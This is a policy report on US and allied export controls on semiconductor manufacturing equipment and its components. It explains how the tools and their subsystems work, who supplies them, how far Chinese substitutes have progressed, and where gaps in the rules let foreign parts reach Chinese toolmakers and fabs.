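# Export controls on chipmaking tools: foreign-made parts, extraterritorial rules, tariffs and allied alignment

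## Chipmaking tools and the controls on them

Chipmaking tools are the machines that build computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Official texts call them semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. In a chip factory, or fab, a wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, and each step adds material, removes it or checks the result. Tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make nearly all advanced tools. All three governments restrict the sale of these tools to China, but they restrict the parts inside them much less.

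### What the tools do

Lithography tools print the circuit pattern by projecting light from a patterned plate onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines make their light in high-pressure chambers and steer it through lenses. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use even shorter wavelengths. McGuire (2025) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Protecting the Foundation* that an EUV machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. The tin turns into a plasma that gives off extreme-ultraviolet light, and a series of mirrors carries that light to the wafer. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship.

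Etching tools cut the printed pattern into the material underneath. The most advanced ones use a plasma, an ionised gas, to remove whatever the pattern leaves exposed. The hard part is stopping the etch at the right atomic layer across billions of features at once.

Deposition tools lay down the thin films that etching tools then carve. The most precise deposition tools add one atomic layer at a time, and one extra layer can ruin a production run. Deposition and etching are especially important to China because a fab without EUV machines can still make fairly fine patterns by printing the same layer of the chip several times on DUV machines, with extra etching and deposition in between. This is slower and costlier, and more of the chips fail.

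Inspection tools, also called metrology tools, measure the other machines' work. They use electron beams, X-rays and interferometers, which measure tiny distances from the way light waves overlap, to examine structures far smaller than a virus. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, so engineers need these tools to find out which one went wrong.

Five companies dominate the business. ASML, which is Dutch, leads in lithography and is the only maker of EUV machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American. Applied sells almost everything except lithography, Lam is strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA is strongest in inspection. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied and also makes the machines that coat wafers for lithography. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party,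 puts the five firms' combined share of the world market at 80–85%. The committee compared their revenue of $97.5 billion with a 2024 market of $117.1 billion, but the share is an estimate because their accounting years differ. The same five led TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, with ASML first at $27.5 billion.

China is the five toolmakers' largest customer, and its purchases have grown sharply while the controls have been in place. The committee found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the companies in 2024, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022.

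### Why governments restrict them, and which chips count as advanced

The official reasons are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote that advanced chips go into weapons systems and surveillance, and that AI built on them makes military planning and decisions faster and more accurate. AI needs many of these chips because more computing power allows better models and more copies of them at work. A ban on selling AI chips to China works only while China cannot make its own, so McGuire, who worked on these controls in government and wants them tightened, calls chipmaking tools the foundation of the whole policy. The controls have limited China's ability to make AI chips, though by how much is uncertain. IAPS expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1–2% of what US companies produce. The House committee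 collected estimates for 2025 ranging from at most 200,000 to 800,000 AI chips for Huawei, China's main designer of them, compared with more than 14 million for US companies.

The American rules apply their strictest treatment to "advanced-node" chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* sets the line for each of three types:

- Logic chips, which do the computing, count if they are at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or if their transistors stand up from the surface instead of lying flat.
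- NAND chips, which store data, count at 128 layers or more.
- DRAM chips, the working memory of a computer, count if they meet any one of three tests: a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through each piece of silicon.

The test for vertical connections targets high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips depend on. The bureau revised the DRAM definition in December 2024 to account for stacking, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, so older summaries give the threshold as 18 nanometres. A fab counts as advanced if it makes any of these chips. Much of the world's logic production still uses older generations and falls outside the thresholds, whereas memory makers upgrade their fabs continually,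 so the memory thresholds cover most of the memory China makes.

### Four kinds of control

American law restricts chipmaking tools in four overlapping ways. Most apply only to items "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). These are goods made in the United States or shipped from it, and some foreign-made goods.

A country-wide control applies to an item regardless of who in China wants to buy it. This list covers more than three dozen types of tool, such as machines that plate cobalt onto wafers, and nearly all of them are useful only for advanced chips. When the bureau revised the list in 2023, a commenter pointed out that it covered electroplating but not electroless plating, which does the same job without a current, and the bureau added it. The control also covers parts specially designed for the listed tools. It excludes tools that both old and new fabs need, including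 many of ASML's immersion DUV machines. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, 70% of those ASML sold, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive anything subject to the EAR, however ordinary. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on it since December 2020. But the list's effect depends on how strictly officials grant licences, and the House committee found that the bureau adopted a permissive policy for SMIC and kept approving exports of tools to it. Controls that work by name are also easy to get around. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that several unlisted fabs linked to Huawei stood across the street from listed ones.

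An end-use control depends on how the buyer will use the item and what the seller knows about that use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, anything subject to the EAR needs a licence if the seller knows that it is going to an advanced fab in China. Where the seller cannot tell how advanced the fab is, the requirement still covers chipmaking tools, materials, software and technical know-how. The rule matters for companies such as CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. As of late 2025 CXMT was not on the Entity List, but American toolmakers still needed licences to supply its fabs, which made advanced memory.

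The clause in the same regulation that matters most for parts covers toolmaking. It requires a licence to send China any item that is subject to the EAR and named on the US control list if the item will go into making chipmaking tools or their components there. An American power supply for a Chinese etcher may therefore need a licence, while an equivalent made in Japan without enough American input falls outside the EAR. The bureau normally presumes refusal, but it reviews an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job, so each uncontrolled foreign part weakens the case for refusing a licence for its American equivalent.

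Limits on US persons apply to people and companies rather than goods. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a US person needs a licence to ship, help to ship or service an item for an advanced Chinese fab, even when the item is entirely foreign. An American firm would need one to maintain a Japanese etcher at such a fab. According to McGuire, all US companies stopped their maintenance work at these fabs, both on site and online. A large exception exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, so an American engineer employed by a Dutch toolmaker falls outside this prohibition.

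### From Fujian Jinhua to the rules of December 2024

The controls grew from individual cases into a system over about six years. In 2018 the first Trump administration put the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, making it the first Chinese chip manufacturer to lose access to American tools in this way. It nearly went out of business. In 2019 the administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell EUV machines to anyone in China. That restriction has probably had more effect than any other, since no other company makes the machines and China had not produced a commercially working one by late 2025. The administration added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020.

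Until September 2022, the stated aim was to keep China a couple of generations behind. That month Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rules three weeks later, on 7 October. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced computing chips and certain manufacturing items, and widened controls on sales for supercomputers and chipmaking. It also introduced the first country-wide list of tools aimed at China's advanced production, along with the end-use control and the limits on US persons described above.

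Companies complained that Washington had acted alone, and many commenters on the rule warned that foreign suppliers would take the sales and that customers would design American products out of their supply chains. The bureau replied in October 2023 that the security concern was too urgent to wait for an international agreement. By then, after long American diplomacy, the Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own controls, which largely match the American country-wide list. Their controls are looser on sales to particular fabs and, as McGuire told Congress, restrict parts for China only if they are specially designed for tools on the country-wide lists.

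The October 2023 rule, which took effect that November, added more types of tool and moved all the controlled tools into older entries on the control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security thought would help other countries adopt similar controls. The bureau's next large step, published in December 2024, added further tools, restricted high-bandwidth memory and created new foreign direct product rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A foreign direct product rule (FDPR) brings a foreign-made item under American jurisdiction because American technology, software or equipment was used to make the item or something inside it. The new rules could have reached almost every tool in the world, since every tool contains chips, but the bureau exempted thirty-three countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

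### The AI Action Plan and the gap in parts

In July 2025 the second Trump administration officially acknowledged the gap in its AI Action Plan. A short passage in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy from a database of AI policy documents, says that the United States and its allies control exports of the major chipmaking systems but "do not control many of the component sub-systems". It tasks the Commerce Department with developing new export controls on these sub-systems but does not name them or set a date.

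Under the plan, allies should follow American controls and should not "backfill", which means selling China what American firms no longer may. If they do, the United States should use tools such as the FDPR and secondary tariffs to bring them into line. A secondary tariff is a duty on one country's goods because of that country's dealings with another, so the United States could tax imports from the Netherlands or Japan because of those countries' sales to China. The plan does not specify which goods would face the duty or how high it would be.

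Some evidence suggests that backfilling happened. McGuire, citing the House investigation, said that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese companies off limits to US firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Some of that growth may have come from fabs that were expanding anyway, and the committee did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But the faster growth in sales to restricted companies is what one would expect if those companies had turned to suppliers that could still sell to them.

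The plan also calls for plurilateral controls, which are similar rules agreed among a few supplier countries. The older way to coordinate controls is through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of more than forty states. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so there is little hope of new controls there.

The plan is a policy statement and does not bind exporters. Sixteen months after it came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, on chip sales to five more countries and on chip fabricators. The bureau's summary of that rule does not cover the parts of chipmaking tools.

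The plan's few paragraphs raise three questions. First, which parts of a tool are hard to replace, and how do they reach Chinese buyers? Second, how far can Washington control parts made abroad, whether through the FDPR, the de minimis rule (which is based on the share of controlled American content in a foreign product) or the threat of tariffs? Third, why do the allies' controls still differ from the American ones after years of talks, and would a deadline such as the one in the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, bring them into line?

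## The parts inside a chipmaking tool and who makes them

A toolmaker designs a machine, buys many of its parts from other companies and assembles them. CSET (2021), a think tank at Georgetown University, noted that toolmakers cannot make tools without specialised components, just as fabs cannot make chips without tools. Pan (潘, 2022), in *半导体设备零部件*, a study for a Chinese stockbroker, put parts at about 90% of toolmakers' operating costs and about half of a tool's value. There are many suppliers, most of them not widely known. TechInsights' *Ceramic Electrostatic Chucks and Pedestal Heater Summary* (2025) draws on data from more than 160 suppliers.

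### Inside a plasma etcher

A plasma etching tool contains nearly every type of part found in chipmaking tools, and Chinese companies already build etchers. Their share of the dry-etching market rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024, according to CSET. An etcher usually has several vacuum chambers around a central robot, each etching one wafer at a time. According to Minsheng Securities (民生证券, 2022), the equipment around a chamber includes a gas box that mixes and feeds the gas, a power supply that turns the gas into plasma, pumps and valves that create the vacuum, and gauges that track the conditions inside.

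The robot slides a wafer in through a valve, and a chuck grips it from below. The pumps lower the pressure, gas flows in, and the power supply turns the gas into a plasma. Ions from the plasma strike the exposed material, and the pumps remove the debris.

The chamber is a sealed metal box, usually aluminium, with a protective coating and replaceable liners. The showerhead, a plate with hundreds of small holes, sits above the wafer and spreads the gas evenly. Coating the metal is harder than machining it, because the plasma attacks the chamber as well as the wafer, and the coating has to survive for months without shedding specks, any of which can ruin a chip. Chinese suppliers already make these parts for advanced tools. Xianfeng Jingke sells chambers, liners, showerheads and heaters for etching and deposition tools at 7 nanometres and below, according to *深度受益半导体设备多腔化趋势，加热盘业务放量在即* (2026),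 a stockbroker's report that recommended buying the company's shares.

Some valves open to let a wafer through and then seal the chamber behind it. Others sit between the chamber and the pump and control the pressure by opening more or less. A good valve opens and closes a huge number of times in corrosive gas without leaking or dropping particles. Behind the valves, dry pumps remove most of the air, and turbomolecular pumps, whose blades spin tens of thousands of times a minute, remove most of the rest. Both kinds of pump run day and night while etching gases and powdery by-products pass through them.

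A mass flow controller measures the flow of gas and adjusts a small valve to hold it steady. Etching recipes switch between gases within seconds, so the controller has to work both quickly and accurately, and some of the gases corrode it. Controllers of the same model must also deliver the same flow at the same setting, or supposedly identical chambers will etch differently.

The radio-frequency (RF) power supply makes the plasma. Its generator produces a current that alternates tens of thousands to tens of millions of times a second, and the resulting electric field ionises the gas. A matching network between the generator and the chamber keeps adjusting to the plasma's electrical impedance (roughly, its resistance to alternating current), which changes from moment to moment. A mismatch would send some of the power back towards the generator instead of into the gas. Hengyunchang, a Shenzhen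 company that sells RF power supplies, described them in its annual report (恒运昌, *2025年年度报告*, 2026) as among the hardest tool parts to replace with Chinese ones.

Memory chips have increased the demands on power supplies. The most demanding NAND chips need holes 70 times as deep as they are wide, and ions have to reach the bottom of each one. Hengyunchang said the supply must combine several frequencies, pulse them in step, and measure and retune the power within microseconds. Advanced Energy, an American company, took 15 years to get from its third generation of supplies to its fifth, launched in 2023. Its American rival MKS spent $858 million on research and development across all its products between 2023 and 2025. *恒运昌（688785.SH）新股覆盖研究* (Li 李, 2026), a broker's study of Hengyunchang before its share sale, found that Chinese supplies lagged most in fast matching, in running several frequencies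 and in the specially shaped voltages that control how ions hit the wafer in advanced etching.

The electrostatic chuck is a ceramic plate that holds the wafer flat. A voltage on electrodes buried inside the plate attracts the wafer, much as a rubbed balloon sticks to a wall. Helium between the plate and the wafer carries heat away, and heaters inside the plate correct the temperature zone by zone, because small temperature differences change the width of the lines on the wafer. The manufacturer has to bond ceramic and metal without warping or cracking them and finish the surface almost perfectly flat. The chuck must also release the wafer promptly when the voltage is turned off.

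Other ceramic and quartz parts surround the wafer, including the ring at its edge and, in some types of chamber, the windows that let in radio waves. These parts wear out, so a fab keeps buying them long after it has bought the tool.

Robots move wafers between chambers in a vacuum, where ordinary lubricants would evaporate and contaminate the chips. They must place each wafer within a fraction of a millimetre, thousands of times a day. The control electronics include sensors that track pressure, temperature and the light from the plasma. That light changes colour when the etch reaches a new material, and a computer then stops the process. Much of this control hardware resembles other industrial electronics, but the software and recipes take years to develop.

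### Inside an immersion DUV scanner

An immersion DUV scanner has fewer types of critical part than an etcher, and far fewer companies can make them. The light source is a laser that excites a mixture of argon and fluorine to produce light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Its pulses must be intense, and they must be almost a single colour because the lenses focus different wavelengths at slightly different points. McGuire told Congress that their timing can vary by no more than a few trillionths of a second. Two companies make these lasers for the leading scanners: Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan.

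The lenses shrink the pattern onto the wafer. Their material must be exceptionally pure, because any impurity absorbs ultraviolet light and heats the glass. McGuire said that a defect the size of a bacterium would destroy the image. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. In its 2024 annual report, quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML told investors that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Nikon, the other maker of immersion scanners, makes its own lenses.

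The stages carry the wafer and the patterned plate past the light in opposite directions. They accelerate rapidly but must keep the two aligned to within a few nanometres, and the film of water must move across the wafer without leaving bubbles or droplets. ASML's advantage here comes partly from decades of tuning the stages, sensors and lenses together, so a rival that bought a good stage would still have to do most of that tuning.

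Chinese companies are working on these problems. Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier, has reportedly built a prototype DUV machine that the chipmaker SMIC was testing in 2025, and its sister company ZETOP makes precision optical equipment. But the House committee found in October 2025 that China had not produced a commercially viable DUV scanner, although a 2015 state roadmap had set 2025 as the target for an immersion machine. Chinese toolmakers that lacked optics as good as Zeiss's had turned to less efficient designs.

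For now China prints its advanced chips on imported machines. It has several hundred DUV scanners, and *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that they could almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies (the individual pieces of silicon that go into chips) in 2026. Spare parts and upgrades for those scanners therefore matter, as do parts for new Chinese ones. In 2021 CSET recommended that the United States and its allies control exports of light sources for immersion machines, arguing that China was already trying to make lithography parts itself and that imports would let it skip years of expensive work.

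### Who supplies each part, and how far China has got

McGuire told Congress that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems. European companies, including Zeiss and the Swiss company VAT, hold some of the most specialized positions. VAT held around 70% of the market for vacuum valves in chipmaking and related industries, according to VAT Group's *Annual Report 2025*. Atlas Copco of Sweden owns the pump brands Edwards and Leybold, according to DIResearch's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Spare Parts Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025).

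Electrostatic chucks are largely a Japanese business. QYResearch (2025), a market-research firm, estimated that the five largest makers of ceramic chucks earned 78% of world revenue in 2024. Six of the nine companies it named are Japanese. Some toolmakers make their own parts, and Global Industry Analysts lists Lam Research as a chuck producer.

The markets for these parts are small. QYResearch valued the ceramic chuck market at $1.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of world spending on chipmaking tools. China's chip industry bought 6.56 billion yuan (roughly $0.9 billion) of RF power systems that year, according to figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Li reproduced. A supplier can therefore earn very little from a part that tools worth tens of billions of dollars need, which limits the sales a government gives up by restricting the part.

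Chinese ability varies enormously from part to part and is strongest in machined metal. Fortune Precision, a maker of machined parts and gas lines, increased its revenue by 17% in 2025 but made its first annual loss since listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked why, noting that revenue per unit had fallen by 60% for its mechanical and electromechanical parts and 23% for its gas systems, according to the company's published reply, 富创精密's *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026). A shift towards smaller, cheaper items could explain some of that fall, but a trade with many capable suppliers would also be expected to have rising sales and shrinking margins. An American ban on machined parts would probably have little effect.

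Chinese suppliers have made more progress on ceramic parts than on chucks, which are harder to make. Kematek sells ceramic parts to NAURA, AMEC and Piotech, the leading Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, and to the lithography company SMEE. 珂玛科技's *2025年年度报告* (2026) names all four as customers. Xianfeng Jingke was still developing its chuck line in June 2026.

RF power supplies are the best-documented case. Frost & Sullivan estimated that Chinese-made units accounted for under 7% of the Chinese chip industry's purchases in 2023 and under 12% in 2024. The 2023 figure appears in *招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), the draft prospectus of Hengyunchang (恒运昌). The leading foreign suppliers were MKS, Advanced Energy, Hüttinger of Germany and Daihen of Japan. Hengyunchang says its second-generation supplies can serve 28-nanometre production and its third generation 7 to 14 nanometres. Its fourth generation,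 for 5 nanometres and below, was still at the prototype stage in its 2025 report. The company puts its mass-produced models one generation behind the foreign leaders' newest.

| Part | Leading suppliers | Market share | Evidence of Chinese ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers, liners, showerheads | Specialist machining firms in many countries | No dominant firm | In volume for etchers at 7 nm and below (2026) |
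| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | VAT about 70% (2025) | No reliable recent estimate |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (UK), Leybold (Germany), Ebara (Japan) | No reliable figure | Hengyunchang still resold Japanese and German pumps in 2025 |
| Mass flow controllers | Horiba and Fujikin (Japan), MKS (US) | No reliable figure | History: 1–5% Chinese-made in 2022, in Pan. Hengyunchang's own sensor chip was at its first trial in 2025 |
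| RF power supplies | MKS and Advanced Energy (US), Hüttinger (Germany), Daihen (Japan) | Foreign firms about 88% of China's market (2024) | Under 12% Chinese-made (2024); volume products for 7–14 nm |
| Electrostatic chucks | Shinko, NGK and TOTO (Japan), Entegris (US) | Top five 78% (2024) | In development at Xianfeng Jingke (2026) |
| Other ceramics | Kyocera and NGK (Japan) | No reliable figure | Kematek supplies the main Chinese toolmakers (2025) |
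| Wafer robots | Brooks (US), Rorze (Japan) | No reliable figure | Chinese firms sell them. History: 1–5% Chinese-made in 2022 |
| DUV light source | Cymer (US), Gigaphoton (Japan) | These two dominate | No commercially viable Chinese scanner (October 2025) |
| DUV lenses | Zeiss (Germany) | Sole supplier to ASML | Probably the widest gap |

A low Chinese market share is weak evidence of what Chinese part makers can do. Toolmakers who can still buy the best foreign part usually will, so the 12% share for RF supplies may understate how many Chinese supplies they could use if they had to. It may also overstate how much of an advanced etcher Chinese firms could power, if their sales are mostly for less demanding steps. The trend is clearer than the current level of ability. Yole Group, a market-research firm, estimated in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*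 (2026) that the Chinese-made share of China's tools rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, and each of those tools is a possible sale for Chinese part makers.

### When a part is a chokepoint

If Washington banned sales of American vacuum pumps to Chinese toolmakers, the toolmakers would buy Japanese or German pumps instead and still ship their etching machines, while American firms would lose the revenue. The ban would work only if Chinese firms could not make an adequate pump and nobody else would sell them one. The American share of the pump market does not show whether either condition holds.

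A tool's design can be treated as a list of slots, each of which needs one type of part. Each slot has its own list of companies that can make the part to the required standard. A Chinese toolmaker can build the tool if every slot has at least one company that is willing and legally able to sell. A sales ban by a group of countries makes the tool impossible to build if any slot has suppliers only in those countries, even when every other part is available.

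The table below applies this to an imaginary Chinese-built advanced etcher with six slots. The supplier lists simplify the real market. In this example, Chinese firms can make only the chamber to the standard the tool needs.

| Slot | Suppliers at the start | After US firms leave | After Japanese firms also leave | After European firms also leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF power supply | US, Japan, Europe | Japan, Europe | Europe | None |
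| Vacuum valves | US, Japan, Europe | Japan, Europe | Europe | None |
| Vacuum pumps | Japan, Europe | Japan, Europe | Europe | None |
| Mass flow controllers | US, Japan | Japan | None | None |
| Electrostatic chuck | US, Japan | Japan | None | None |
| Machined chamber | US, Japan, China | Japan, China | China | China |
| **Can the tool be built?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

The American ban alone only shifts orders to suppliers in other countries. Once Japan joins, the tool can't be built, because no supplier remains for the flow controllers or the chuck. If Europe had joined instead, the tool could still be built despite European firms' strong positions in valves and pumps, because Japanese firms make every type of part in the example.

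Small changes to the lists would change the answer. LK Engineering, a South Korean firm, also makes ceramic chucks. If it sold to China, Chinese toolmakers could still get chucks, and the control would depend entirely on flow controllers. If a Chinese firm then made a good enough flow controller, a US–Japanese ban would fail and Europe's cooperation would become essential after all. But if the tool also needed a part that only American firms could make, Washington could stop it alone. McGuire says the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron contain such parts, but does not name them. Chinese etchers may not contain any, since a Chinese designer who expects American sanctions has good reason to avoid them.

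Whether a part is good enough depends on the standard it has to meet. Hengyunchang's second-generation power supply may be good enough for an etcher making 28-nanometre chips but not for one making 5-nanometre chips. In between, a tool with a worse part may still work but etch more slowly or ruin more wafers. The test is all or nothing, so it doesn't count this damage, which may be most of what a control achieves.

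It also leaves out quantity. Suppose each etcher has four chambers and each chamber needs two RF generators. If the suppliers still willing to sell can deliver 1,000 suitable generators a year, China can build at most 125 of these etchers a year, however many chucks and pumps it has. Hengyunchang ran its factory at 111% of rated capacity in 2024 and 99% in 2025, so it could not have replaced the foreign suppliers quickly even where its products were good enough. A 70% share like VAT's also matters because other valve makers would need time to multiply their output.

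### Interchangeable parts and qualified parts

Toolmakers dislike depending on one supplier, so they often design a tool to accept competing parts from several vendors. McGuire gave this as the reason that uncontrolled Japanese parts undercut the American restrictions so badly. If a Japanese power supply fits the same space, runs at the same frequencies and takes the same commands as an American one, a Chinese toolmaker can switch by doing little more than ordering the Japanese part. Hengyunchang's catalogue shows what such substitution could look like. Besides its own power supplies, the company resells vacuum pumps, flow controllers and direct-current supplies, all from brands it lists as Japanese or German.

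Switching suppliers is harder when a part has to be qualified, meaning tested and approved by customers for a particular tool. An RF power supply has to be qualified first by the toolmaker and then by the fab that uses the tool. Hengyunchang wrote that customers do not readily change supplier once the fab has approved the design. Fabs want every copy of a tool to behave identically, and a new power supply can alter the plasma slightly, so engineers may have to retune recipes and run test wafers before they trust the output. A fab that has approved one supply therefore can't easily replace it with another, even one with identical specifications.

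This gives a one-country control some force, at least temporarily. An American ban on an already qualified American part can hold up production until a replacement passes its tests. It has much less effect on a new Chinese tool, whose designers can choose a Japanese or Chinese part from the start. Zeiss's lenses are the extreme case because Zeiss and ASML develop the optics and the scanner together, and no alternative lens exists for the machine.

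Hengyunchang replaces and repairs imported RF supplies in installed tools at Chinese fabs that can no longer get spares or service from the original suppliers because of the Entity List. Technical services brought in only about 0.5% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Li, so this work shows that fabs can replace a qualified part, but not that they can do so on a large scale.

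Once a toolmaker has switched to another supplier, the difficulty of switching makes it harder for the foreign supplier to return. Hengyunchang began working with Piotech, China's leading maker of deposition tools, in 2018. By 2024 it was Piotech's largest supplier of RF power systems, Piotech accounted for more than 60% of its sales, and Piotech owned 3% of its shares. An American company that lost those orders to a ban would have to qualify again to win them back, and would be competing with a supplier in which its customer holds a stake.

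## How foreign parts reach China despite the controls

Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA and AMEC buy foreign parts to build into new machines, and fabs such as SMIC's buy them to keep imported machines running. American law treats the two kinds of purchase differently, and Japanese and Dutch law barely restricts either.

China depends heavily on both foreign chipmaking machines and foreign parts. McGuire told Congress that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing finer than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Many Chinese tools contain foreign parts, so a fab that had to do without those too might not manage even 90 nanometres.

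### Parts for new Chinese tools

An American company asked to sell a power supply to a Chinese toolmaker designing an etcher may need a licence, depending on what the part is, what the buyer will do with it and who the buyer is.

The country-wide list covers parts that are "specially designed" for listed tools, a term with a technical meaning in American export law. A part made for use in a listed tool normally counts. But the definition excludes ordinary fasteners such as screws, and any part that matches, in function, performance and fit, one already used in a product with little or no control on it. A power supply that works only in one advanced etcher therefore needs a licence, while a model that also runs in etchers for older chips may not. Suppliers like to sell the same model to as many customers as they can, so this second exclusion probably covers many parts.

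The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) end-use control on toolmaking covers some exports that the list does not. It applies to building almost any chipmaking tool in China, including tools for older chips, and it covers parts that pass through third countries. An American company needs a licence to send a listed sensor to a Japanese manufacturer if it knows the sensor will end up in a power supply for a Chinese toolmaker. If the Japanese manufacturer buys a Japanese sensor instead, there is no American export and the control does not apply.

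The control covers only items on the US control list, so it leaves out many ordinary industrial parts, even American ones. An American company may sell such a part to a Chinese toolmaker, knowing that it will go into an etcher, as long as the toolmaker is not on the Entity List.

That makes the Entity List important, because its entries normally cover even such ordinary parts. McGuire said the vast majority of Chinese toolmakers are on it. BIS added a large batch of companies in December 2024, including ACM Research (Shanghai), several NAURA companies and Beijing Sevenstar Flowmeter, a parts maker whose devices measure and control gas.

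Licences to sell to listed companies have become scarce. According to BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100, most of them for sales to SMIC and Huawei, while the agency granted only 16 new ones between April and December 2025. Spread evenly over four years, the Biden licences would come to about 390 every nine months. The agency chose the comparison to flatter its present leadership, and a count of licences doesn't show how much the goods were worth. Even so, a fall that large suggests that an American parts company now has little chance of selling to a listed toolmaker.

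A Chinese toolmaker can buy parts from Japan. According to McGuire, the allies control specially designed parts but don't otherwise restrict sales to Chinese toolmakers. A Japanese company can therefore ship a catalogue-model power supply without a licence, even if the buyer is on the American Entity List. The toolmaker can then use it to build an etcher and sell the etcher to a Chinese fab without any foreign government's approval.

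The table shows how these rules combine. The rows for Japanese and European parts apply only to parts with too little American content or technology to fall under the EAR.

| Part | Buyer on the Entity List | Buyer not on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| American, specially designed for a tool on the country-wide list | US licence needed | US licence needed |
| American, on the control list for another reason | US licence needed | US licence needed if the seller knows it will go into toolmaking |
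| American, not on the control list | US licence needed | No licence needed |
| Japanese or European, specially designed for a tool under country-wide control | Licence needed from the supplier's own government | Licence needed from the supplier's own government |
| Any other Japanese or European part | No licence needed | No licence needed |

A toolmaker gains from having an affiliate that is not itself a listed company. The affiliate can freely buy American parts that are not on the control list. It can also buy parts that are on the control list if the American seller does not know, and has no reason to know, that they are for toolmaking. McGuire gave Congress several examples of unlisted affiliates among chipmakers. He described GTX Semiconductor as a "cut out" created to get around the restrictions on its parent, the listed research centre ICRD, and said the memory maker YMTC had a network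 of subsidiaries designed to help it acquire restricted equipment.

American suppliers also have factories outside the United States. Until December 2024, overseas subsidiaries of American toolmakers could sell certain equipment to some listed Chinese fabs even though their parent companies could not. The foreign direct product rules that BIS introduced that month closed much of this gap for tools, and American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs over the next three months.

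The number of foreign parts Chinese toolmakers buy is harder to establish than what the law permits. McGuire said that purchases from allied companies had significantly weakened the American controls, but he gave no figures. Foreign companies held 88% of China's market for RF power supplies in 2024, but that share includes American suppliers and predates most of the effect of the December 2024 listings. It therefore cannot show whether Japanese and German companies have since replaced American suppliers.

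### The temporary licence for less sensitive parts

BIS has made an exception to the end-use control on toolmaking, but it isn't another gap that Chinese toolmakers can use. Under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), a temporary general licence lets companies send certain items to China without applying for permission each time. The items include ordinary electronic components, lower-grade inspection and test equipment, and some tools and parts that BIS had just added to the control list.

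The licence applies only if the recipient is making parts or equipment for a company based in the United States or a closely allied country. An American toolmaker can use it to supply a Chinese workshop that assembles a subsystem for the toolmaker's machines, but NAURA can't use it to get components for a NAURA etcher. BIS said it extended the licence to avoid disrupting chip supply chains.

Its expiry will mainly hurt American and allied toolmakers with Chinese suppliers. They would have to apply for individual licences, which BIS normally reviews under a presumption of denial when the recipient is a Chinese company. Some toolmakers would probably move the work out of China. That might slow Chinese workshops that learn from foreign customers and then sell to domestic ones, but it would not stop Japanese or European companies from selling to Chinese toolmakers.

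Under the December 2024 rule, the licence expires on 31 December 2026, and *Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), a notice on how exporters should declare such shipments, gives the same date. The licence may already have been removed, because the paragraph that used to contain it was marked "Reserved", meaning it is empty, in the regulations BIS had online in April 2026. Yet in July 2026 the eCFR text of the end-use control still referred exporters to the licence. A company that relies on it should ask BIS before shipping anything, and in any case has less than four weeks left to use it unless BIS extends it again.

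### Spare parts and repairs for foreign tools

Chinese fabs already own a great deal of foreign equipment, and American and allied rules differ most on whether manufacturers can service it. The limits on US persons have ended American servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (June 2026) reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies maintain equipment in Chinese fabs, even equipment they would no longer allow to be sold there.

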